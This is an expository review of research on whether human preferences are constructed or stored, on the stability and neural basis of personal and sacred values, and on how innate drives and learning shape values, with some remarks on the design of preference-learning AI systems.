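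Even at its strongest, the effect changes how much money people think a thing is worth, not how they rank it. When Ariely and colleagues asked people to rank the noise among annoyances such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off, the starting price made no difference. The participants seem to have known how unpleasant the noise was compared with other things, but not what it was worth in cents. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* goes further, questioning whether people always know if they find even a familiar activity pleasant. The title refers to the boy in Mark Twain's novel who has to whitewash a fence and gets his friends to pay him for a turn.

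### Explaining a choice that nobody made

People may also not notice when an answer presented as theirs is not the one they gave. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which of the two faces was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons behind the choice, but on a few trials they used a card trick to hand over the rejected one. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Many explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down, and some praised details, such as earrings, that only that face had.

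The researchers called this choice blindness. It is strong evidence that people can make up reasons for a choice afterwards without knowing it. It is weaker evidence about the choice itself, because a participant may have had a real but slight preference when she saw the pair of faces and forgotten it within seconds. People would surely notice a swap if the choice mattered a lot to them, and probably even if it were as minor as what to have for lunch.

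### Values assembled while deciding

Researchers who think the brain calculates preferences need to explain how. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people stated how much they would pay, up to $3, for each of 60 snacks. The participants then made 210 choices between pairs of snacks in a brain scanner. They chose the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

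Many psychologists attribute such inconsistency to noise. In their models, the brain repeatedly samples how good each option seems and keeps a running total of the difference:

change in total = k(v₁ − v₂) + noise

Here v₁ and v₂ are the values of the two snacks and k is a constant. The person chooses the first snack when the total reaches an upper limit and the second when it reaches a lower limit. If the values are close, the total takes longer to reach either limit and is more likely to reach the wrong one, which explains why hard choices are slow and erratic.

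Averaging 100 samples cuts the error to a tenth of a single sample's if the errors are independent, but it cannot remove an error that all the samples share. Zylberberg and colleagues think that samples of value are all influenced by the person's state of mind. They give the example of seeing French fries and realising that one wants something salty. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose pretzels get 4 for saltiness and 1 for sweetness, and a cake gets 1 and 4. If both qualities count equally, each snack is worth 2.5. If seeing the pretzels shifts the weights to 0.6 for saltiness and 0.4 for sweetness, the pretzels are worth 2.8 and the cake 2.2. The craving for salt may then last into the next few choices and favour peanuts too.

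The data fit this idea. Some pairs of snacks came up twice, and people were more likely to repeat their choice when the two occasions were close together. For 26 of the 30 participants, their other choices predicted a given choice better than their stated prices did. A model in which successive samples were correlated reproduced these patterns, with a correlation of about 0.11 between samples a second apart.

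On this account, people calculate values as they choose, and the values vary with context, but the calculation starts from existing tastes. The woman in the example liked both salt and sugar before she saw any pretzels, and only the weights she gave them changed. Sampling is therefore compatible with existing preferences, and it may even explain how a person with lasting tastes could make inconsistent choices.

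### Whether choosing changes what people want

Since the 1950s, psychologists have also claimed that choosing changes preferences. In the classic experiment, people rate several items, choose between two they rated equally, and then rate everything again. The rating of the chosen item usually goes up, and the rating of the rejected one goes down.

In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that people's ratings of two options can move apart after they choose between them, even if their preferences don't change. Suppose a woman likes one print at 5.5 and another at 4.5, but carelessly rates both 5 at first. Asked to choose, she will probably take the one she likes more. If she then rates them accurately, the ratings will have moved apart by a full point, but her choice only revealed a difference that was absent from her first ratings.

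One remedy is to compare these people with others who rate everything twice before they choose. The choice cannot have caused any change between the second group's two ratings. Another remedy is to deceive people about what they chose, as in the choice blindness experiments, since a choice they never made cannot reveal what they like. But Zylberberg and colleagues note that participants may suspect the trick and say nothing.

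Katharina Voigt and colleagues used auctions, in which a careless bid costs money. Participants bid for snacks, chose between snacks they had bid similar amounts for, and then bid again. Bids for the chosen snacks rose relative to bids for the rejected ones, and the researchers reported that the artefact could not explain the change.

Zylberberg and colleagues tested for changing values without asking people for a second set of prices. They assumed that each choice adds an amount δ to the value of the chosen snack and subtracts the same amount from the rejected one, and looked for the δ that best explained each person's later choices. The best-fitting δ averaged 18 cents, on a scale that ran only to $3. The updated values also predicted how long people took to decide, and they matched activity in the vmPFC better than the original prices did.

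Chen and Risen's artefact could explain some of this, because the updating might be correcting prices that were wrong from the start. If so, the method should work equally well when run backwards from the last choice to the first. It worked better forwards, so the values must have changed during the session. It also worked better forwards in one other dataset, but not in two more, where participants had switched every 40 trials between picking the snack they liked more and the one they disliked more.

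The test shows that values changed, but not that choosing changed them. When Zylberberg and colleagues applied the test to their sampling model, they again found a positive δ for every participant, even though choices in the model don't affect value. The snacks' values drift on their own, and a choice shows which way they have drifted. A person who picks the pretzels twice may like them more because she chose them the first time, or she may have wanted salt both times.

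### Values relative to the other options

Another proposed mechanism starts from neurons' limited range of firing rates. In divisive normalisation, the brain divides the value of each option by the combined value of everything on offer:

code for option i = vᵢ / (σ + v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + …)

Here σ is a constant. If σ is 1 and two options are worth 10 and 8, their codes are 10/19 and 8/19, or about 0.53 and 0.42, a gap of 0.105. Adding a third option worth 6 raises the divisor to 25, so the first two codes become 0.40 and 0.32, and the gap between them shrinks to 0.08.

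The better option still has the higher code, so without noise the third option would not affect the choice between the original two. But neural activity is noisy, and noise is more likely to reverse a smaller gap. If each code varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, the better of the two original options would have the higher code about 77% of the time without the third option and about 71% of the time with it. A mediocre extra dish on a menu could make a diner slightly worse at choosing between the two best ones.

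In 2013, Kenway Louie and colleagues reported this effect in people choosing among three snacks. Sebastian Gluth and colleagues failed to replicate it in two preregistered experiments, one of which closely copied the original. A more valuable third option attracted people's gaze but did not make their choices between the other two less accurate. Supporters of normalisation have disputed this conclusion, and the effect on human choices is at best uncertain.

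Normalisation would still be a modest form of construction, because the 10 and the 8 could be stored values that never change, with only their neural codes depending on the other options available. This dependence also makes the hypothesis hard to distinguish from Hayden and Niv's view that such neurons signal relative preference.

### The case for preferences that exist beforehand

Charles Plott, who had tried and failed to remove the reversals, proposed in 1996 that people have preferences but must discover them. He argued that people respond impulsively and inconsistently to an unfamiliar task, but find out what they want with practice, feedback and something at stake. The markets that finally eliminated preference reversals fit this view.

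Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, take a middle position, that people construct preferences at first and that these become stable with experience. A man expecting his first child does not know whether he wants a heavy pram, which might be steadier, or a light one, which might be easier to steer. A mother who has already pushed a heavy one knows she wants a light one. To study how such preferences develop, Hoeffler and Ariely tested 84 students with annoying noises that differed in loudness, length and how many points students earned for enduring them. Some students only read descriptions, while others also heard the noises. A third group chose between pairs in which one noise was plainly better, and a fourth had to make trade-offs, such as enduring a louder noise to earn more points. All the students then made 45 choices among new noises. Preferences settled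 fastest among those who had faced trade-offs.

Preferences that settle may still be constructed. Ariely and colleagues' participants also gave orderly answers after their first price, and that price had come from an arbitrary question. If people discover their preferences, those who start with different numbers should move toward the same answer with experience, whereas if people construct them, each person could settle near their own starting point. In the noise experiment, nine rounds did not bring the two groups closer. Ariely and colleagues also ran auctions in which groups of six to eight people competed for payment to hear the noise. Bids within each group became more alike, but groups that had started at 10 cents stayed apart from those that had started at a dollar.

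Nine rounds may be too few for people to discover their price for noise. But the markets that removed the reversals don't show whether preferences are stored or constructed either. A player who loses money whenever her prices contradict her choices will learn to make them agree. She could do so by lowering her price for the long shot or by choosing it more often, and she can't learn from the penalty which of these reflects what she wants.

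The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argues that people have inherent preferences, which he defines as stable components or dispositions that exist in a person "even before being tested" (quoted in Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, 2008, *The Synthesis of Preference*). His example was a pillow in a shop that he wanted as soon as he came across it. Kivetz and colleagues think that such dispositions are usually broad. A child who has never eaten chocolate may already be disposed to like sweet things, and will show it by preferring chocolate to broccoli when she first tastes them. Someone who wants a fast computer may not know how many processor cores she wants, so she decides in the shop, where the display can easily influence her.

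They also agree with Simonson that laboratory experiments exaggerate construction. Researchers become known for counterintuitive results, so they design tasks likely to produce them. Lichtenstein and Slovic, for example, balanced their bets so that the average payoffs were nearly equal, and Chen and Risen's artefact arises in experiments that deliberately use items with equal ratings. If one bet had been worth ten times as much as the other, few people would have reversed their preference. Most experiments also measure an effect within minutes and do not check whether it lasts. These criticisms are fair, but the casino players were not in a laboratory, and many everyday choices are also between similar things.

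Kivetz and colleagues add that some of the best-known evidence for construction depends on preferences that people already have. In the decoy effect, a shopper is torn between a cheap camera and a better, dearer one. The shop then adds a third camera that costs as much as the dearer one but takes worse pictures, and more shoppers buy the dearer one. The decoy can work only on people who already prefer good pictures to bad ones. A formula from Tversky and Simonson allows for both influences:

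V(x, S) = v(x) + θ·g(x, S)

Here v(x) is the lasting value of option x, g(x, S) is what x gains or loses from the set of options S, and θ is the weight of that context. Context has no effect if θ is 0, and lasting value hardly matters if θ is very large. The experiments suggest that the relative influence of the two depends on the question. Whether the keyboard is worth more than the trackball depends almost entirely on lasting value, but context can strongly affect the keyboard's price in dollars.

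### Learning from answers that the question may have shaped

In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Edelman (2021) observes that recommender systems, like welfare economics, are built on the assumption that people's choices express what benefits them. He thinks people keep making this assumption despite its known problems partly because choice data is simple, detailed and available for everyone. How an AI system should use this data depends on whether preferences are stored or constructed.

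If people hold fixed preferences and report them with error, the designer's problem is mostly statistical. The system can ask the same question in several ways, estimate how each way distorts the answer, and correct for it. For bets, that would mean collecting both choices and prices and modelling the tendency to overprice long shots. More data would bring the system's estimates closer to people's actual preferences, but it would still have to assume which kind of answer is less distorted, because that can't be determined from the choices and prices alone.

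If people calculate their preferences from lasting tastes and a passing state of mind, the system should learn both. From thirty snack choices in one afternoon, it could learn a lot about what someone wanted that afternoon, but less about what she usually wants. It would probably learn more about her usual preferences from ten choices on each of three days. The system could also ask about broad dispositions and do the rest of the calculation itself. For example, a shopping assistant could find out that its user wants a fast, quiet computer, and then work out how many cores to look for.

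Plott's view suggests giving people experience before taking their answers seriously. A system helping someone choose where to live could arrange a week in each town, then ask her to weigh real trade-offs, such as a longer commute against a garden. It should give her later answers more weight than her early ones. Hoeffler and Ariely's results suggest this would make her answers more stable, though not necessarily more accurate.

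The hardest case is a preference that did not exist until the system asked. In the experiment with three noises, some participants were given starting prices of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in that order. If one AI had used that order and another had used the reverse with similar people, the first would have concluded that 30 seconds of the last noise was worth 45 cents to them, and the second 63 cents. Further questions might not have exposed the mistake. In the nine-round experiment, people's later prices remained consistent with their first ones, so later answers would have seemed to confirm each AI's estimate. An AI that accurately predicts a person's answers may therefore have learned preferences she already had, or its questions may have created them and she may be remembering her earlier answers.

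Designers could test whether the opening question affects people's answers by varying it at random. If the answers stay the same, people probably had an answer beforehand, or at least a robust way of working one out. If the answers differ, the system should record a range rather than an average. Asking people to confirm what the system has inferred would be a weaker check. Someone who explains why she chose a face she had rejected might also accept a false statement that she prefers short replies, and even explain why she does. Experiments with photographs alone can't show how often this would happen.

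An AI assistant that records a preference as a range still has to decide how to act within it. If a woman would pay anything from $5 to $30 for a bottle of wine, her preferences do not determine whether her assistant should buy one for $25. The assistant could ask, "Would you pay $25?", and she might say yes. But her answer would partly result from the question, and it could raise what she pays for wine from then on. The assistant would do better to consider something she had already decided, such as how much she wants to save this year, because broad aims may be steadier than the prices she would pay.

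## Personal and moral values, their stability and their traces in the brain

The amount a woman wants to save this year is a preference, since she could rank one amount above another. Her reason for saving, perhaps to keep her family secure, is a personal value. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* notes that such values hold across situations. People can therefore use the same value to judge many kinds of options, and they rank it only against other values. Security can count in favour of a pension and against a motorcycle, but someone who cares a great deal about it may not know which of two pensions she prefers.

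### Schwartz's theory

The most widely tested theory of personal values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It has ten basic values in four groups:

| Group | Basic values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Conservation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
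| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism (concern for all people and for nature) | Self-enhancement |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. People who rank one value highly tend to rank its neighbours highly too, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict, because an action that serves one often harms the other. If a trait correlates with one value, its correlation with the others should fall around the circle, reach a low point on the far side and then rise again. In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) found this pattern in the correlations between values and a score that adds up gene variants associated with neuroticism.

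The smoker's conflict also fits the circle, since the pleasure of a cigarette falls under hedonism and her health under security.

### How much values change

People can grow more cautious as they age while the most cautious among them remain the most cautious. Psychologists therefore track the average level of a value separately from its rank order, meaning how people rank by how much they care about it.

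*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* follows a German panel whose members were 21 on average in 1990 and in their mid to late forties by 2016. The correlation between people's scores in one round and the next was about 0.5. It rose from 0.46 at the start to 0.72 at the end for conservation, and from 0.55 to 0.65 for openness to change. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 means that a person who scores higher than another on a value in one round has a two-in-three chance of scoring higher than them again in the next. At 0.72, the chance is about three in four. These figures probably understate the stability, because questionnaire answers contain some error. If only 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, an observed correlation of 0.5 would imply a true one of about 0.71.

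On average, older people care more about conservation and self-transcendence, and younger people more about openness to change and self-enhancement. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* points out that a survey taken at one time cannot show whether values change with age or differ between generations. Someone born in 1940 is older than someone born in 1990 and has also lived through different events. Schwartz suggested three causes of value change in adults: upheavals such as war or economic crisis, physical decline, and life events such as becoming a parent or retiring.

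*A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* reports that people's highly important values were much more stable than their less important ones, whereas strong personality traits changed about as much as weak ones. Someone who gives a value the highest possible score cannot raise it later, which could explain part of this difference. But personality questionnaires also have a top score, and strong traits were not similarly stable.

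### Estimates from twins

Researchers use twins to estimate how much of the variation between people comes from genes. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if identical twins are more alike, doubling the difference between the two correlations gives the genetic share, A:

A = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal)

C = r_identical − A

E = 1 − r_identical

C is the share of variation due to the environment that twins have in common, and E is the share due to everything that makes identical twins differ. In *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden*, scores for cooperativeness correlated at 0.59 in 423 identical pairs and 0.40 in 408 fraternal pairs. That gives 0.38 for genes, 0.21 for C and 0.41 for E. Cooperativeness is not one of Schwartz's values, though it resembles benevolence. *The winding roads to adulthood* gives a genetic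 share of 0.53 for environmental concern, which resembles part of universalism. Zacharopoulos and colleagues add that twin studies find some of the same genetic influences on values and personality.

A genetic share of 0.38 means that genetic differences account for 38% of the variation in cooperativeness among people in one population. It does not mean that 38% of any one person's cooperativeness comes from her genes, or that this part cannot change. E, the share assigned to nonshared environment, also includes measurement error, as *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* notes, so a poor questionnaire makes a trait look less heritable.

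### Values that people refuse to sell

Some researchers look for traces of people's general outlook in the brain by comparing political groups. According to *Ideological values are parametrically associated with empathy neural response to vicarious suffering*, scalp recordings showed more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex in liberals than in conservatives during a task that sometimes required people to hold back a response. The task had no moral content, so the difference may concern how people handle conflicting signals rather than what they value.

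Experiments on particular commitments are more informative. Psychologists call a value sacred if a person refuses to trade it for money or other material goods, whether or not it is religious. In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) tested whether the brain treats such a value as a very large benefit or as a rule. They scanned 32 adults, who first read 124 statements one at a time, such as "You are a Pepsi drinker" and "You are willing to kill an innocent human being". The participants then chose between the two statements in each of 62 opposing pairs.

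After the scan, participants learned that they could sell their answers. To sell one, a participant named a price from $1 to $100 and rolled dice for a number up to 100. If the number was higher than her price, she sold the answer for that many dollars and had to sign a document that stated the opposite. The researchers treated an answer as sacred if the participant refused to name a price for it.

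The participants, including 11 who were not scanned, put an average of 59% of their answers up for sale. Six to fourteen months later, people gave the same answer to 96.4% of the sacred pairs and were less consistent on the others. They said they had based 73% of their sacred answers on right and wrong, compared with 28% of the rest.

The main brain results come from the first reading, before participants knew about the sale. Sacred statements produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction (TPJ), where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, and in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which other researchers have linked to recalling rules. Statements that people would sell produced more activity in parietal areas that also responded when people weighed costs and benefits. The OFC responded about equally to both kinds of statement, whereas it should have responded most strongly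 to the sacred ones if a sacred value were a huge benefit.

Berns and colleagues conclude that people retrieve sacred values as rules. This is partly a reverse inference, from brain activity to a mental process, and the temporoparietal junction also responds when people think about what others believe. The researchers reduced this problem by asking participants how they had made their decisions and using the answers to locate the areas for rules and for costs. The frontal result also held when they excluded statements about illegal acts. But finding no difference in the orbitofrontal cortex of 31 people is weak evidence that the region was not involved in valuation.

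The offers were also smaller than they look, because each participant received the average over all the items. With 62 items, even a roll of 100 added only about $1.61 to her pay. Berns and colleagues admit that the expected payment per item was low, but reply that few people asked for prices near $100, which suggests that a higher ceiling would have made little difference. That might be true of a ceiling of $200, but we can't infer from it who would have refused a million dollars.

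*Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* reports scans of 30 supporters of an Al Qaeda associate. They rated their willingness to fight and die at 6.6 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.8 for other values, and they answered faster about the sacred ones. Parietal areas were less active for sacred values, which agrees with Berns and colleagues' results. The inferior frontal gyrus was also less active, but it largely overlaps the ventrolateral area where Berns and colleagues had found more activity. The conflict may come from the tasks, since Berns and colleagues' participants read statements, while these participants decided whether they would fight and die for a value. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* cautions that results from people selected for extreme views may not apply to others.

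### Kinds of moral violation

According to moral foundations theory, people have several distinct moral concerns: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Its opponents argue that all moral judgement is about harm. For *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology* (2023), Hopp, Amir and colleagues scanned 64 people while they judged short descriptions of behaviour. Some described moral violations, such as cheating on a test, and others described odd conduct, such as drinking coffee with a spoon. Moral violations of every kind drew more activity than odd conduct did from a common set of regions, including the TPJ and the medial prefrontal cortex, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns in the brain*. But a computer program could also identify the kind of violation a person was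 judging from finer patterns of activity. Liberals and conservatives also differed in their responses.

These results partly support both camps. The shared regions also help people work out what others think, so they may not be specifically moral. The distinct patterns may not be specifically moral either, because stories about betrayal differ from stories about indecency in many ways, and the program could have used any of those differences. René Weber, who led the research, said in PsyPost's *New neuroscience research provides fascinating insights into the mystery of moral cognition* (2023) that his team was trying to replicate the decoding in other datasets.

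In *Four-dimensional neural space for moral inference*, Chen, Santavirta and colleagues (2026) scanned 96 people as they watched 70 minutes of a film about the Finnish Civil War, without asking them for judgements. Another 43 people rated the film, clip by clip, for care, betrayal and 18 other qualities. The ratings fell into four groups, which the researchers call virtue, vice, hierarchy and rebellion, rather than the theory's six. The TPJ and the nearby inferior parietal lobe responded to all four.

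The four groups may depend heavily on the choice of film. Ratings for respect for authority and for actions that affect a whole group rose and fell together, as one might expect in a story about soldiers, but they might not in a family drama. Chen (2025), a preprint of the same work, compares these results with a map of social perception. Regions that responded to more social features of a film also responded to more moral features, so some of the activity may come from watching people, whatever they are doing.

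### Moral judgement after brain damage

*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) tested whether normal moral judgement requires the vmPFC. The study compared six patients who had vmPFC damage on both sides of the brain with 12 patients who had brain damage elsewhere and 12 healthy people. The six vmPFC patients had largely intact intellect, but little capacity for empathy, embarrassment or guilt. All three groups read 50 scenarios. Some described an impersonal harm, such as diverting a runaway boxcar from five people toward one, and others described a personal harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

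The groups gave similar answers about impersonal harms, but on 13 difficult personal dilemmas, the odds that a vmPFC patient would approve of the harm were 4.7 times those of a healthy person. If healthy people approved 40% of the time, the patients would approve about 76% of the time. In eight easier cases, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, every patient rejected the harm, so the patients could still tell right from wrong. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that, without the usual emotional reaction, the patients relied on explicit norms, including the norm of doing the most good overall.

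*Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* cites two other groups, led by Ciaramelli and Thomas, that also found patients with vmPFC damage more willing to endorse harming one person to help several. It also describes an experiment by Moretto and colleagues in which vmPFC patients, unlike healthy people, showed no emotional skin conductance response before endorsing a harm. The behavioural finding has therefore been replicated, though most of the patient groups were small.

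Researchers disagree more about the explanation. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Patients with vmPFC damage reject unfair offers more often than other people, which looks like too much emotion rather than too little. Koenigs and colleagues answer that the damage weakens feelings for others but also makes anger harder to control. *The role of social cognition in decision making* doubts that a simple change in emotion can explain both results, and notes that the game involves real money while the dilemmas are hypothetical.

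Another possibility is that the patients attend too little to what people intend. Young (2010) used scenarios that separate harmful intentions from harmful outcomes. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of lesion studies, vmPFC patients judge mainly by the outcome. *The role of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral cognition* (2024) proposes instead that the basic problem is with value, because such patients also struggle with complex decisions that involve no emotion. Damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory and imagining scenes, can have the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016), patients with this damage approved of harming one person to save others less often than healthy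 people did.

A larger recent experiment makes it doubtful that vmPFC patients care more about everyone's welfare. Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, compared 28 patients with vmPFC damage, 21 people with other brain damage and 124 healthy people. Participants learned which of two symbols paid out 75% of the time and which 25%. In some blocks they won money for themselves, in others for a stranger, and in others the points were worth nothing to anyone. Relative to their accuracy with the worthless points, the vmPFC patients learned less accurately than both other groups when playing for a stranger. This deficit was associated with damage to part of the vmPFC, the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex. Learning to help is not the same as wanting to help, but we would not expect people with a stronger concern for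 the general good to be worse at it.

### The price of another person's pain

Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, tested moral choices with real consequences. Each of 175 volunteers made 172 choices between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer. The shocks were mildly painful and went either to the volunteer or to an anonymous stranger, but the volunteer always kept the money. At the end, a computer picked one choice and the researchers carried it out. Leaving aside the extra weight that people give to losses, their model of the choices was:

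ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Here Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ measures the aversion to harm. The volunteer is indifferent when ΔV is zero, so the price of a shock is κ/(1 − κ). If Δm is in pounds, the price is about 43p for a κ of 0.3 and about 72p for a κ of 0.42.

Most people asked for more money to shock the stranger than to shock themselves. In the first experiment, with 89 volunteers, those on a placebo wanted 44p per shock to the stranger and 35p per shock to themselves. Those who had taken citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effect of serotonin, wanted 73p and 60p. In the second experiment, with 86 volunteers, levodopa (L-dopa) did not significantly change either price, but it narrowed the gap between them. Volunteers on levodopa gave the stranger ten more shocks on average than those on placebo.

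Neither drug changed how much pain people could stand. The effect of citalopram grew with the dose relative to body weight. The levodopa result is less certain because it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), and a direct comparison did not establish that the two drugs affected the gap differently.

### Whether a sacred value can have a weight

Crockett and colleagues' model could describe someone who refuses to sell at any price, but only by giving money a weight of zero. As κ approaches 1, the price of a shock rises without limit, and at 1 no amount of money is enough. In the model, that person would also be indifferent between £1 and £20 for the same number of shocks, whereas people who would never sell their faith still like to be paid more for their work.

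Economists sometimes use a lexicographic ranking instead, which compares options on the sacred value first and uses money only to break ties. It violates the continuity axiom, which monkeys' choices satisfied in Grabenhorst and colleagues' study. A person who ranked life first in this way should never drive, even to work, because driving slightly raises the chance of killing someone.

A large but finite penalty allows people to drive. Suppose an AI system assigns a penalty of $1 million to signing away a belief. It would refuse every offer in Berns and colleagues' auction, but so would a system with a penalty of $101, so we cannot tell from the refusals which penalty is right. Both systems would also sign away the belief for enough money. The first would do it for $1,000,001, and would accept a one-in-ten-million risk of doing it for anything over ten cents.

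A penalty on outcomes also works differently from a rule. If the penalty is $1 million per death, the AI would push one man off the bridge to save five people, because that lowers the total penalty by $4 million, whereas someone with a rule against killing would not push him. The designer could penalise only the deaths that the AI itself causes, but she would still have to choose the size of the penalty.

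It would be better to treat the sacred value as a constraint. The AI would first discard any action whose chance of breaking the rule exceeds some limit, perhaps one in a million, and then choose among the rest by ordinary values. A large enough penalty may lead to the same choice in any one situation, but how large it must be depends on the offers. A penalty of $101 works when offers stop at $100 but fails when someone offers $1,000. However, a constraint doesn't determine what to do when every available action breaks a rule. The limit on risk is also a kind of trade-off, and the designer has to ask people about it because it can't be measured with an auction.

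A designer can therefore assign a sacred value a number that reproduces someone's refusals over a limited range of offers, but the number does not measure what the value is worth to her. This would be true even if Berns and colleagues were wrong about the brain, because the difficulty comes from the refusals themselves. The designer also has to find out exactly what a person refuses to do. Berns and colleagues' participants sold their answers more often than they had said they would change their behaviour for money. They may have overestimated their own integrity or seen a signature as minor compared with giving up a belief for life.

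### How far stable values answer the case for construction

People in Ariely and colleagues' noise experiment could have stayed consistent by remembering the price they had named a few minutes before. Members of the German panel can hardly have remembered how they had rated tradition years earlier, so their consistency is better evidence that something lasts. It is strongest for the values people care about most. A person who refuses to say that she would kill an innocent human being has not made up her view because a researcher asked. (Questions like that one also help to explain why Berns and colleagues' participants were 96.4% consistent, since few people would ever change their answer.)

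But the lasting part of a person's values is mostly a ranking of broad aims, which leaves many particular preferences open. Someone who has put benevolence first all her life might give a charity $20 or $200, depending on the amount printed on the donation form. Even a moral preference can shift when it is expressed as a price. A single dose of citalopram raised the price volunteers put on a stranger's pain by about two thirds, but it seems unlikely to have changed their minds about whether hurting strangers is wrong.

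Stable values therefore count against the strongest claim about construction, that people have no preferences until someone asks, but are consistent with the weaker claim that people work out prices and make close decisions on the spot. The smoker may have valued her health above her pleasure for twenty years without deciding whether a month free of cravings is worth $50 or $500 to her.

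## How innate drives and learning together form values

The smoker cares about her grandchildren and about what her colleagues think of her, but her genes contain no information about any of these people. Genes can encode a taste receptor that responds to sugar, because sugar has the same chemistry everywhere. Most people come to care about colleagues and justice, but genes can't specify a response to those concepts in the same way. Each person forms them from experience, and the neurons that represent them probably differ from one brain to the next.

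The prediction-error theory doesn't explain how this happens, because it takes the reward r as given. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, imagines that an acquaintance, Rita, says something about politics that implies he is stupid. His understanding of her remark consists of activity in certain neurons in his cortex, and this activity makes him feel bad. His genes can't have connected those neurons to the feeling, since he learned everything he knows about Rita and politics during his lifetime. Learning alone doesn't explain the connection either, because a learning process needs a signal of what counts as correct, and something in the brain has to produce that signal. Byrnes calls this a version of the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols come to refer to anything in the world.

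Byrnes acknowledges that one could avoid the problem by denying that the brain learns its concepts from scratch. One could also deny that the bad feeling has an innate source. Against this, he argues that children crave admiration from a very young age, even when it brings them no obvious benefit. He adds that he would be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks secretly thought well of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could help him more. The second argument is weak, since someone who has learned that the admiration of important people usually helps might enjoy it even when it can't. Young children are better evidence because they have had less time to learn.

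### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts with more or less random connections and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its circuits follow genetic instructions. It supplies reflexes, innate drives and reward signals. According to an essay on the theory in the magazine Asterisk, squirrels and people have learning subsystems with much the same structure, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive one another because their steering subsystems reward different things.

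Byrnes describes a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that responds to undernourishment by producing hunger, making food more rewarding, and reducing fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. The steering subsystem also has its own access to the senses. The superior colliculus, in the midbrain, reacts to simple cues for faces, movement and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene. Such innate detectors are crude. In the preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes gives the example of a circuit that detects skittering spiders, which would also respond to a harmless centipede and might miss a venomous spider that was sitting still.

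### Thought assessors

A spider detector can't explain why a woman shudders when someone tells her that there is a spider behind her. For this, Byrnes proposes circuits that he calls thought assessors, probably in the striatum and nearby areas. Each one receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one particular reaction of the steering subsystem, such as goosebumps, crying or flight. The simplest rule that would do this is:

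prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α(S − prediction)xᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if a concept is active in the cortex and 0 if it isn't, and wᵢ is the weight that the assessor gives to that concept. S is 1 if the steering subsystem produces the reaction and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the learning rate α is 0.5, both weights start at 0, and the woman first meets a spider in her kitchen:

| Event | S | Prediction | Weight of "spider" afterwards | Weight of "kitchen" afterwards |
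|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in the kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen, no spider | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Spider in the garden | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Kitchen, no spider | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

The weight shifts from the irrelevant concept to the relevant one. If someone then mentions a spider behind her, the word activates the concept and the assessor predicts a reaction of 0.75, although her brainstem has detected nothing. Byrnes thinks such a prediction can trigger the reaction. Her innate fear would then follow her understanding of spiders, which is far better than her brainstem's. The brainstem would not need to represent the concept "spider", because it would only receive a prediction of its own response.

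Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of assessors. One of them predicts valence, which is roughly how good or bad a thought is overall. The others provide more specific information. For example, an assessor that had learned to link a lever with salt could supply the memory that Dayan and Berridge's explanation of the salt-deprived rats requires.

The rule could also go wrong. If the woman were daydreaming about Taylor Swift when the spider appeared, her assessor might connect the fright with the singer. Byrnes suggests that an innate reflex prevents this by forcing her attention to the spider before the assessor learns anything.

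The steering subsystem could also control when an assessor learns. Baby geese follow whatever suitable object they see between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, which is usually their mother but can be a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a crude visual circuit trains a "mother" assessor during those hours, and that the assessor then permanently stops learning. The gosling would end up attached to one particular goose, even though its genes specified only a rough shape and a time. He offers this as an illustration and says he hasn't read enough about imprinting to know whether it is correct.

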